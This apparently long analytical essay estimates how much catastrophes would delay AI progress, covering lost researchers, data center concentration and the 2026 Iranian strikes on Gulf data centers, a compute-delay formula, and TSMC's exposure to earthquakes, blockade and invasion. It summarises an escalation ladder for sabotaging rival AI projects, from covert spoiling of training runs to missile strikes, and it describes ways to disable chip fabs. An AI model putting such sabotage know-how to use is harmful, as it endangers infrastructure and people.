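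In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

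The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country first had to produce plutonium in an economy that the war had wrecked, which would have been slow even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and they also accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

A well-known experiment seems to count against the importance of tacit knowledge. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they only had to design a bomb on paper, and much of the missing tacit knowledge that delayed the Soviet Union and Britain was in the engineering.

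Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi are entirely right, the delay would be limited. The Soviet Union and Britain took only somewhat longer to build an atomic bomb than the original inventors did. If the same holds for AI, and a destroyed lab had been two years ahead of every surviving group, the survivors would need roughly two years to recover its know-how. They might need less, since they would know that what the lab had achieved was possible and would have better computers than the lab had when it started.

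AI research probably depends less on tacit knowledge than bomb making does. Making a bomb involves physical skills such as casting metal and shaping explosives, and TSMC's engineers also need a great deal of physical skill to make advanced chips. An AI lab's methods are mostly in its code. The training code specifies a model's architecture, its data and nearly every setting, and anyone with the right machines can run it.

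The code doesn't include the reasons behind those settings. A newcomer would not know which alternatives had failed, which small experiments give misleading results at large scale, or what to do when a training run starts to go wrong. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a large language model it released in 2022, hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta published the engineers' logbook, so people can write down much of this experience, but responding to a slightly different failure still takes judgment.

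Nuclear weapons designers also had simulation programs, with up to a million lines of code. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs did not remove the need for human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Nobody has published a count of the people who have led a frontier training run from start to finish. The number may well be in the dozens or low hundreds, which would make these people a much more fragile resource than the labs' thousands of other staff.

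But people who have never led such a run can learn by doing smaller ones, and the labs train models constantly. AI know-how also goes out of date quickly, so some of what the lost experts knew would soon have been useless anyway. Similarly, in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study, lab heads in older laboratories, whose specialized equipment was presumably closer to obsolete, changed their research direction more and recovered.

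### AI systems as stand-ins

The scientists in these studies had no machine that could do part of a dead colleague's job. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs, and they would keep working after an earthquake in San Francisco. Both their weights and people's brains contain skills that nobody has written down, but engineers can copy only the weights.

METR found that AI has greatly sped up research at Anthropic, but this does not show how much of the research would continue if the people doing it disappeared. That depends on whether AI can do some of the work on its own or only makes those people faster.

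If AI only multiplies what people do, its contribution shrinks when a lab loses staff. By Tadepalli's formula, a lab that lost 90% of its researchers but kept all its computers would then improve its software at 28% of its previous speed.

Now suppose AI can do its present share of the research without supervision. Cotra's estimate implies that AI has sped up each Anthropic researcher's work tenfold. In that case, AI does about nine-tenths of the work, and the lab would still run at about 95% of its previous speed. If AI accounts for only half of Anthropic's acceleration, which is still more than Tadepalli thinks, the formula implies that AI has not quite doubled the lab's research labor, and the lab would run at about 70% of its previous speed.

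| Assumption about AI's share of the research | Speed after losing 90% of researchers |
| --- | --- |
| AI only multiplies what people do | 28% |
| AI works alone and has nearly doubled research labor | 70% |
| AI works alone and has raised research labor tenfold | 95% |

The true figure is probably in the lower half of this range, since writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research. Someone also has to choose which experiments deserve scarce computing time, notice when a promising result is an error and decide when to commit to a training run that takes months. Experience matters most for these tasks. Anthropic's large new office lease in San Francisco also suggests that its managers don't expect AI to carry on without people soon.

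A lab might reasonably refuse to let its AI continue the research alone, even if the AI could. The surviving tenth of the staff would have to check the work of systems that produce far more than they can read, while those systems design their own successors.

AI would be more useful in training replacements. A new employee could ask it why the lab had abandoned a method two years earlier, and it could search the code, the experiment logs and the dead researchers' messages for the answer. Physicists who tried to copy the Trinity bomb had no such tool. It would work much better if a few experienced people survived to point out its wrong answers, so losing all of a lab's experts would be far worse than losing nine out of ten.

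The labs could measure some of this without waiting for a disaster. A lab could send a research team on vacation for a month, leave the team's AI agents running with the usual computing budget, and see how much the agents got done.

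## Data centers and the loss of a region's computing power

AI systems can do the work of missing researchers only while they have computers to run on. An earthquake in San Francisco would leave most of those computers intact, but storms, power failures and missiles can disable data centers.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 large AI data centers. At full load, their computing equipment would draw 15.7 gigawatts, and cooling and other overheads would raise that to 20.4 gigawatts. Fifteen of the sites are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. In September 2026, when Epoch AI tracked 86 sites, it estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is mostly at smaller or less conspicuous sites and is probably more spread out.

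The five campuses with the most computing power are all in different states. The table gives their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

| Campus | State | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Rough share of world AI compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 4% |
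| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 3% |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 2% |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | 2% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 2% |

The shares depend on an estimate of the world's total computing power. The Decoder gives 15 million H100-equivalents for January 2026, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), gives 17.1 million in its yearly AI Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the total should now be between 35 and 40 million. The figures for single sites are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that a fifth of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

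No two of these five campuses are within 200 miles of each other, so an earthquake or storm would be unlikely to destroy more than one. But the largest campuses hold a slowly growing share of the world's computing power. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, which is somewhat faster than the world total is growing now. The largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 are still spread out, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. The one in Wisconsin would draw 2,263 megawatts.

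Regions outside the United States have much less computing power to lose. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries together. China's share also isn't concentrated in a few giant campuses like the American ones. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

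The Persian Gulf's share is small today, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have announced projects that would total 8 to 10 gigawatts, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. That is more than half the power that Epoch's 99 sites combined can draw now. However, many of these projects may never reach their full size.

Data centers in general are distributed differently from those used to train AI. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and most of them do ordinary cloud work such as storing files and running websites. The densest cluster in the world is in Northern Virginia, near Washington, where many of the early internet's networks met. Cloud customers want servers close to them because distance adds delay. Training a model doesn't require fast responses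 to users, so companies can build training campuses wherever they can get enough land and electricity.

The loss of Northern Virginia would be a disaster for banks, hospitals and government agencies, but most AI training capacity would survive. It would still disrupt AI labs' work, because they use the same cloud services as other companies. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of a day.

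### When a campus fails during a training run

In a large training run, many thousands of chips work together on one model and exchange results after every step. If the data center campus loses power, the run stops and the chips lose everything in their memory. Engineers then have to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. If they save a checkpoint every hour, they lose half an hour of work on average.

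Restarting a training run is routine. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

If the whole campus is destroyed, training can resume only from a checkpoint stored somewhere else. A full checkpoint contains the model's weights and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint is roughly 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can carry to another state in about 20 minutes. Keeping a recent copy elsewhere is therefore cheap for a company that spends billions on chips.

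Keeping a recent checkpoint at another site would be well worth the money. Suppose that a run takes 120 days and that a missile destroys the campus on day 90. The lab needs two weeks to set up the run at another site, where it can get only half as many chips. If a recent checkpoint has survived, the remaining 30 days of work take 60 days, and the model is about six weeks late. If the only checkpoints were on the campus, the lab has to start again, and the model is more than seven months late.

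Two weeks may be optimistic if the other site has different chips. Amazon and Google use their own chips, Trainium and TPUs respectively, while most other owners buy from Nvidia. Code that runs well on one of these can run badly on another until engineers rewrite parts of it. But a run may not take up a whole data center, so a lab may not need a replacement as large as the campus it lost.

Finished models are much safer than a training run in progress. Companies answer customers' requests from many data centers, each of which must hold a full copy of the weights. An earthquake in Memphis or a war in the Gulf would not erase a model that is also running in Oregon and Ireland. Unreleased models are more exposed, because labs have good reason to limit the number of copies a spy could steal. An encrypted backup in a distant vault would reduce the risks of both loss and theft.

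A lab that loses a campus has to decide what to cut, because its remaining chips are already in use for customers' requests, other training runs and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the campus had 30% of the lab's chips and the lab cut everything equally, the formula Tadepalli uses implies that its software would improve at about 85% of the usual speed, leaving the lab nearly a month behind after six months. The lab could protect its research by turning customers away, but it would lose revenue that pays for the chips.

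A lab that lost its data centers could rent some of the many chips that frontier labs don't use now. But Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If they do, most of the spare capacity would belong to the lab's direct competitors.

Labs can reduce their dependence on one campus by training a model at several sites at once. Google did this with Gemini Ultra in 2023, and Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites with dedicated fiber so they can work on the same training run. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed on small models that sites can combine their copies about 500 times less often than in ordinary training with little loss of quality, so the connection between sites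 does not need to be very fast.

Whether splitting a training run across sites makes it safer depends on the software. If the remaining sites can continue when one fails, a run across four equal sites loses a quarter of its speed. If the run needs every site, a failure at any of them stops it, which makes a four-site run more fragile than one on a single campus.

### Natural hazards and the power grid

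Many American data centers are in places with serious natural hazards. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed 2,660 US data centers of all kinds on federal risk maps and counted how many were in "hot spots", groups of neighboring census tracts that all have high risk. It found 913 (34%) in hot spots for hurricanes, 793 (30%) for tornadoes and 765 (29%) for earthquakes. The hot spots for wildfire, river flooding and coastal flooding each contained fewer than 300.

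These numbers are a poor guide to how often a data center will be destroyed. The federal index estimates a whole neighborhood's yearly losses and adjusts them for how vulnerable its residents are, so a neighborhood full of old houses can score badly even if its data center is sturdy. The study also counts a small server building and a huge campus equally. It is more useful for showing which hazards each region faces. The middle of the country has little hurricane or earthquake risk but many tornadoes and river floods, and a tornado that hit one campus would miss the next.

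Memphis is an exception to the low earthquake risk inland. Colossus 2 and its predecessor Colossus 1 are both there, near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced several earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in the winter of 1811–1812. USGS has put the chance of a repeat within fifty years at 7% to 10%, or about 0.2% a year. Anthropic uses both sites, but they are too close together to be fully independent backups.

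The sites in a region also share an electricity grid, which can fail without any damage to the machines. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract the plans of six large American companies from corporate reports, policy documents and news stories. They project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of these companies' data center electricity demand in 2030. They identify Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland as the main hubs.

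Chen and colleagues then divide each region's data center demand by its generating capacity to get a "Power Stress Index", and treat 0.25 as the threshold for high stress. Ireland approaches 0.5, Oregon is above 0.25, Virginia is between 0.20 and 0.30, and Texas is below 0.10. The projection leaves out SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2. It covers the load on the grid, not disasters, but it does show where a grid failure would affect many data centers at once.

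A grid that is under little stress on an ordinary day can still fail. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and power plants, and more than four million homes lost electricity. The grid's operator said afterward that the system had been minutes away from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Texas has more of the sites Epoch tracks than any other state, and its grid has only weak connections to the rest of the country. The machines would survive a blackout, though, so the delay to AI progress could hardly be longer than the blackout.

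An incident in Northern Virginia shows how quickly many data centers can disconnect from the grid at the same time. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Each fault made the voltage dip across the area for a fraction of a second.

During the first voltage dips, the data centers' backup systems switched briefly to batteries. But many operators had set their systems to stay on backup power after three dips within a minute, until someone switched them back by hand. About 60 data centers therefore disconnected almost simultaneously, and the grid unexpectedly lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. Voltage and frequency rose because power plants were suddenly producing too much, but grid operators brought the voltage down and no wider blackout followed.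 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the incident.

The computers kept running, so the incident interrupted almost no computing. It is still a clear case of a common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly independent parts through one event. Sixty buildings with different owners and separate backup systems reacted the same way to the same fault. A larger loss of demand could damage equipment or set off a blackout, and fewer than 60 buildings could cause such a loss, since Colossus 2 alone is due to reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027.

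Some AI campuses are also more vulnerable to a blackout than the buildings in Virginia. Microsoft has said that it installed no backup generators or batteries for the AI chips at Fairwater Atlanta, because the local grid is reliable and a training run can restart from a checkpoint. This is a sensible way to save money on training, but a long blackout would stop the chips.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

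In early March 2026, a few days after the United States began bombing Iran in February, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and disabled another in the region, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls this the first time that data centers were targets in a war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed to have also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai.

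Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into "availability zones". Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power supply and network connections. The zones are some miles apart, so a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. The March strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones.

The attacks continued for about a month. *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that drones struck the Bahrain site again a few weeks after the first hits, and that the last reported strike came in early April. Shock waves and fires damaged equipment inside the buildings, though the explosions did not level them. Fire suppression systems then flooded some of the equipment, and cooling systems broke down. Amazon stopped billing customers in the UAE region, urged them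 to move to other regions and expected repairs to take several months.

After repairs failed, AWS announced in September that it could not restore the data and machines in one of the three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone. Customers who had kept their data only in the affected places, with no copy in another region, lost it for good.

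CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* says the case shows the limits of spreading data across availability zones. The zones protected customers against independent accidents, but an enemy who can hit one building can hit another 20 miles away. An AI lab therefore needs to keep its checkpoint in a different region, preferably on a different continent.

The strikes had very little effect on AI progress. They hit ordinary cloud data centers in two small countries. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mostly elsewhere. In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long war would not affect global compute growth much unless it escalated dramatically.

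The drone attacks on Gulf data centers may have more effect on where companies build. The World Economic Forum warns that the conflict could cause a lasting slowdown in the Gulf and change how investors price the risk of building there. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran failed to scare investors away, because the region's basic attractions haven't changed. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for 21% of newly proposed giant data centers in the first half of 2026, up from 14% in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). That fits the Middle East Institute's view, but the figure does not separate the Gulf from Europe, where data centers were not under drone attack.

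### How long a loss of chips sets the world back

A simple formula turns the share of chips destroyed into a delay. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows *g*-fold every year, and a catastrophe destroys a share *s* of it. What remains is (1 − *s*) times the stock just before the catastrophe. The world had that much compute *d* years earlier, where

*g*^(−*d*) = 1 − *s*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

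*d* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

Estimates of *g* differ somewhat. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. With *g* = 3, losing a fifth of this compute sets the world total back 2.4 months, and losing half sets it back 7.6 months.

This is the delay on the day after the catastrophe, and it shrinks as long as the factories keep delivering as many chips as they would have otherwise. After *t* years, the stock is still short by *s* times its original size, but without the loss it would have grown by a factor of *g*^*t*. The remaining delay is therefore given by the same formula, with *s* divided by *g*^*t*.

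| Share of world AI compute destroyed | Delay at first, *g* = 3 | Delay at first, *g* = 2.6 | Delay a year later, *g* = 2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (Colossus 2) | 0.4 months | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 13% (the five largest campuses) | 1.5 months | 1.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 2.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 8.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 72% (the entire United States) | 13.9 months | 16.0 months | 4.1 months |

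The last row, the loss of every data center in the United States, goes far beyond a regional catastrophe, and anything that caused it would also cause much other damage. The effects in the rows above it are surprisingly mild. Losing the five largest AI campuses in the world on the same day would erase less than two months of growth in compute.

All of this assumes that new chips keep arriving. If the same event also stopped the chip factories, the delay would grow by a month for each month they were stopped.

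The new chips also need powered data centers to run in. Epoch AI's figures include chips that have been delivered and are ready to install but are not yet running. After a large loss, companies would have more chips than their powered data centers could hold until they built more. They could shorten the wait by retiring the chips in older data centers early and installing new ones in their place. The formula also ignores the retirement of worn-out chips, but this hardly matters while most chips are so new.

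The formula also treats the world's compute as a single pool. If a lab lost a campus holding 40% of its chips and could not rent replacements, it would fall more than five months behind (with *g* = 3), even though the world's total compute would barely fall. The loss would matter little for overall AI progress if a competitor were only a few months behind that lab.

### Sabotage to stop a bid for dominance

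A rival government might want to cause a delay of a few months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate all the others, and that if it lost control, everyone might die. They think governments therefore have reason to prevent any one country from building it alone, and would act before it was too late. Knowing this, no government could expect its own bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear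 age.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of possible attacks. The first is spying on the developers. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might never realize it had been attacked. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

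They also argue that a country could not protect its data centers. No current defense can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a building above ground. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and would push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be hard to cool and expand, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. The UAE is considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, but protecting a cloud data center from drones is much easier than protecting the world's largest supercomputer from a great power.

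One recommendation is to build large AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not kill many people. Abilene and New Carlisle, which host large data centers, are small places, but Colossus 2 is in a city of about 600,000 people.

Critics mainly reply that governments can't observe rival AI projects well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a lab close to superintelligence may look from a satellite exactly like one serving chatbot users. If better software drives an intelligence explosion, the decisive steps could also take place within weeks on chips that were already there. A rival might then strike too late, or strike a harmless project because of a false alarm. Firing missiles at a data center in Tennessee would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed country, which might well respond as it would to any other attack on its territory.

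Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means and to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report violations without revealing secrets. They also think one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But inspections need trust that rivals in a race may not have. And a spy who can read a company's messages still has to judge how near the company is to a breakthrough that its own researchers can't predict.

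The Iranian strikes support only one part of the argument, that data centers are easy to damage. Iran justified the strikes by pointing to American support for the Gulf's AI industry, and there is no sign that it was trying to prevent superintelligence. The buildings it attacked were also in the UAE and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons.

A successful attack on data centers alone would delay AI progress only briefly. Destroying the five largest campuses would set the world's compute back by less than two months, and the attacker would have to keep striking new sites as they opened to prolong the delay. A short delay could be enough if the aim were to stop one project at a critical moment, but to cause a delay of years, the attacker would have to stop the supply of chips.

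## Chip factories in Taiwan: earthquakes, blockade and war

The supply of AI chips depends mostly on Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced processors. A war or a blockade could stop production there, and a large enough earthquake might too. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, so their effects on TSMC are fairly well known, but the effects of a war are mostly guesswork.

### How TSMC makes an AI accelerator

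An AI accelerator is a package that holds one or more large processors and several stacks of memory. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors but hire TSMC to make them, because they own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.

A wafer is a polished silicon disk about 12 inches across. TSMC's machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, then repeat this for dozens of layers. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A wafer spends three months or more in the fab before TSMC cuts it into separate processors. If a fab loses all its unfinished wafers, it will deliver nothing for about that long after it restarts.

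The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processors to their memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version, the processors sit beside stacks of memory chips on a thin slice of silicon that carries very fine wiring between them. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory, come from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. Manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then build the finished accelerators into servers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes.

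TSMC has its headquarters and main research center in Hsinchu, in northwestern Taiwan. It makes 7-nanometer chips in Taichung, farther south, and 5- and 3-nanometer chips in Tainan, in the southwest. (These numbers name generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that most AI chips use versions of the 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. The newest accelerators use the 3-nanometer process. TSMC's main fab for both processes is a group of buildings in Tainan's science park, so that park probably matters more to AI than any other place on the island.

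| Step | Main sites in Taiwan | Taiwan's approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing new processes | Hsinchu | nearly all of TSMC's work |
| 2-nanometer wafers | Hsinchu, Kaohsiung | nearly all of TSMC's output |
| 5- and 3-nanometer wafers | Tainan | about 90% of the world's most advanced chips |
| CoWoS packaging | Taichung, Tainan and smaller sites | nearly all |

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production are rough because TSMC reports its revenue by process, not its output by site. The most quoted figure, that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced chips, dates from 2019. The Council on Foreign Relations puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Both figures cover phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says that Taiwan produces virtually all advanced AI chips, though TSMC's plant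 in Arizona now makes some of the processors.

Packaging is at least as much of a bottleneck as wafers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". If a disaster destroyed only the packaging plants, the world would still have plenty of processors but no quick way to turn them into accelerators.

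### The earthquake record

TSMC has been through several large earthquakes and recovered from all of them within days or weeks.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Recovery at TSMC | Loss after insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-Chi, central Taiwan, September 1999 | 7.6 | one to two weeks for most fabs | — |
| Hualien, eastern Taiwan, April 2024 | 7.2 | over 70% of equipment in 10 hours, all within three days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
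| Chiayi, southern Taiwan, January 2025 | 6.4 | no structural damage; some wafers scrapped | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) |
| Kumamoto, Japan, July 2026 | 7.1 | back to normal within a week | — |

The Chi-Chi earthquake killed about 2,400 people. It started about 70 miles from Hsinchu, where TSMC then had nearly all its fabs, so the ground shook much less there than in the center of the island. The earthquake broke quartz parts inside the fabs' furnaces and damaged a major electrical substation, and Hsinchu's science park went without normal power for several days. Memory chip prices jumped worldwide.

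TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that the 2024 earthquake caused no power outages or structural damage at the fabs and left all the EUV machines undamaged. TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

The January 2025 earthquake released far less energy but cost TSMC more, probably because it struck only about 20 miles from the Tainan science park. Aftershocks also continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. The loss was still little more than half a day's revenue, and TSMC (2025) kept its forecast for the year. Both earthquakes' losses are net of insurance payments, so the physical damage was greater than these figures.

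A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto on July 28, 2026 (Liu, 2026, *TSMC Kumamoto fab faces first major quake test with chip-material supplies secured*). TSMC's plant there had fully returned to normal by August 4, according to *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The quick recovery is encouraging, but the Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chips, for uses such as image sensors, and has less delicate equipment than the fabs in Tainan.

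TSMC recovers quickly partly because it prepares well. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC describes anchoring tools to the floor, isolating equipment from shaking, and planning how to salvage tools and restart production. It builds these measures into new fabs. Modern fabs are also very stiff and strong, because even vibration from traffic outside could otherwise blur the patterns on a chip. After most earthquakes, the main tasks are therefore to inspect and realign machines, replace broken parts and throw away spoiled wafers.

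### A rupture beneath a science park

None of these earthquakes exposed TSMC's most advanced fabs to the strongest shaking. In April 2024, the highest intensity at any TSMC fab was level 5 on Taiwan's scale, which goes up to 7. Active faults run close to the science parks in Hsinchu and Tainan. The one near Tainan's park produced a magnitude 6.1 earthquake in 1946. The fault that caused the Chi-Chi earthquake passes along the eastern side of Taichung, and in places it lifted the ground by more than 20 feet. Taichung's science park opened a few years later, on the other side of the city.

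Anchoring a machine to the floor doesn't help much if the floor breaks or tilts. A rupture directly beneath a fab could crack its foundations, tear the pipes that carry toxic gases and ruin the EUV machines. It would also damage the water and power supply and the homes of the engineers who would make the repairs.

Two Japanese fabs have come closer to this kind of disaster than TSMC has. In April 2016, an earthquake in Kumamoto ruptured a fault a few miles from Sony's image sensor fab, next to the site where TSMC later built its own. Sony resumed making wafers after five weeks but didn't return to full output until the end of July. In March 2011, the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake badly damaged a Renesas fab in Naka, northeast of Tokyo, that made chips for cars. Renesas restarted production in June but didn't restore its earlier supply until September, even though customers and suppliers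 sent up to 2,500 people a day to help.

So an earthquake directly under a science park would probably stop its fabs for three months to a year. The upper end is a guess, because neither Japanese fab had EUV machines, and replacing dozens of those could take longer than repairing the building. But Hsinchu and Tainan are about 120 miles apart, so one earthquake would probably not wreck both. TSMC can also shift some work, because it already moves capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines.

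### A blockade

A blockade could stop all of Taiwan's fabs at once without damaging any of them. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the island normally stores only enough gas for about 11 days. Much of that gas comes from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, where there was a crisis in 2026. Coal stocks would last more than a month, and oil stocks longer.

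TSMC uses a little under a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off other users. But it would have to take that power from homes, hospitals and the armed forces during a crisis. TSMC says in its annual report that brief voltage dips have interrupted production before, and a grid short of fuel would have many more of them.

The fabs also depend on imported chemicals, blank wafers and spare parts. Finished chips leave Taiwan mostly by air, so a blockade that grounded cargo flights would stop new chips from reaching the data centers in Texas and Tennessee even while the fabs in Tainan were still working.

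*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran with US officials and industry representatives. In the exercise, China imposed a "quarantine" on Taiwan, a form of blockade meant to force the island to unify with the mainland. In one scenario where Taiwan gave in, the industry players wanted to keep doing business with TSMC under Chinese control, while the government players saw a serious threat and looked for other suppliers.

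In the other scenario, Taiwan resists, and the supply of the most advanced chips almost completely disappears. The exercise did not allow players to go to war, so they could only abandon Taiwan or accept an economic depression while they built new fabs. Most had not realized how much time and money the fabs would take. Some suggested stockpiling or recycling chips, which Martin and colleagues consider unrealistic.

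Taiwan giving in to China would affect AI progress very differently from Taiwan resisting. If the fabs kept working under Chinese control, the world's output of AI chips might hardly fall, but the Chinese government would decide who could buy them. That could set American labs back by years and move Chinese labs ahead by years.

A blockade would be easier to recover from than an invasion. If the blockade ended after two months, TSMC would still have its buildings, machines and staff. It would need some weeks to restart and about three months to finish new wafers, so the world might lose six months of TSMC's chips.

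### Invasion

In an invasion, either side could destroy the fabs by accident or on purpose, and Taiwan might disable them to keep China from using them.

A 2021 paper in a US Army War College journal proposed threatening to destroy the fabs, in the hope that China would see less to gain from invading. It was the journal's most downloaded paper over the next two years, according to Fortune (2023). A reply in the next issue objected that the United States would be offering to help its partners destroy the one industry that makes them economically important. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the policy would also help China spread distrust of the United States in Taiwan.

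Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also doubt that the threat would work. China's claim to Taiwan is political, so losing the fabs would probably not deter Beijing. They think Taiwan would more plausibly disable key equipment. Its engineers could contaminate the optics of the EUV machines or spoil the masks, the plates that hold the chip patterns. ASML has also reportedly told Dutch officials that it could remotely switch off its machines in Taiwan.

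Taiwan would find it hard to decide when to disable the machines. If it acted early and then won the war, it would have crippled its main industry for nothing, but if it waited too long, Chinese troops might already be inside the fabs. Yadav and Reason point out that individual engineers might make the decision themselves, without orders.

How long the fabs stay shut depends heavily on what stops them. A remote shutdown may be reversible once the owner and ASML agree to undo it. Contaminated optics would need new parts from abroad, and a bombed fab would need a new building and new equipment.

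The people might matter even more than the machines. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to evacuate during an invasion, but they consider moving a crucial few to Japan or South Korea. Picking the right people would be hard, and China could prevent the evacuation if it won quickly. Some evacuees might never return. That would hurt Taiwan but help AI progress elsewhere, because a new plant in Arizona or Japan would need engineers who know how to run a 3-nanometer fab.

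China would probably struggle to run captured fabs. Najafi, of the Institute for Economics and Peace, expects sanctions and the loss of skilled workers to cause major difficulties even if the buildings survived. TSMC's machines also need constant attention from specialists, many of whom work for foreign suppliers that would leave.

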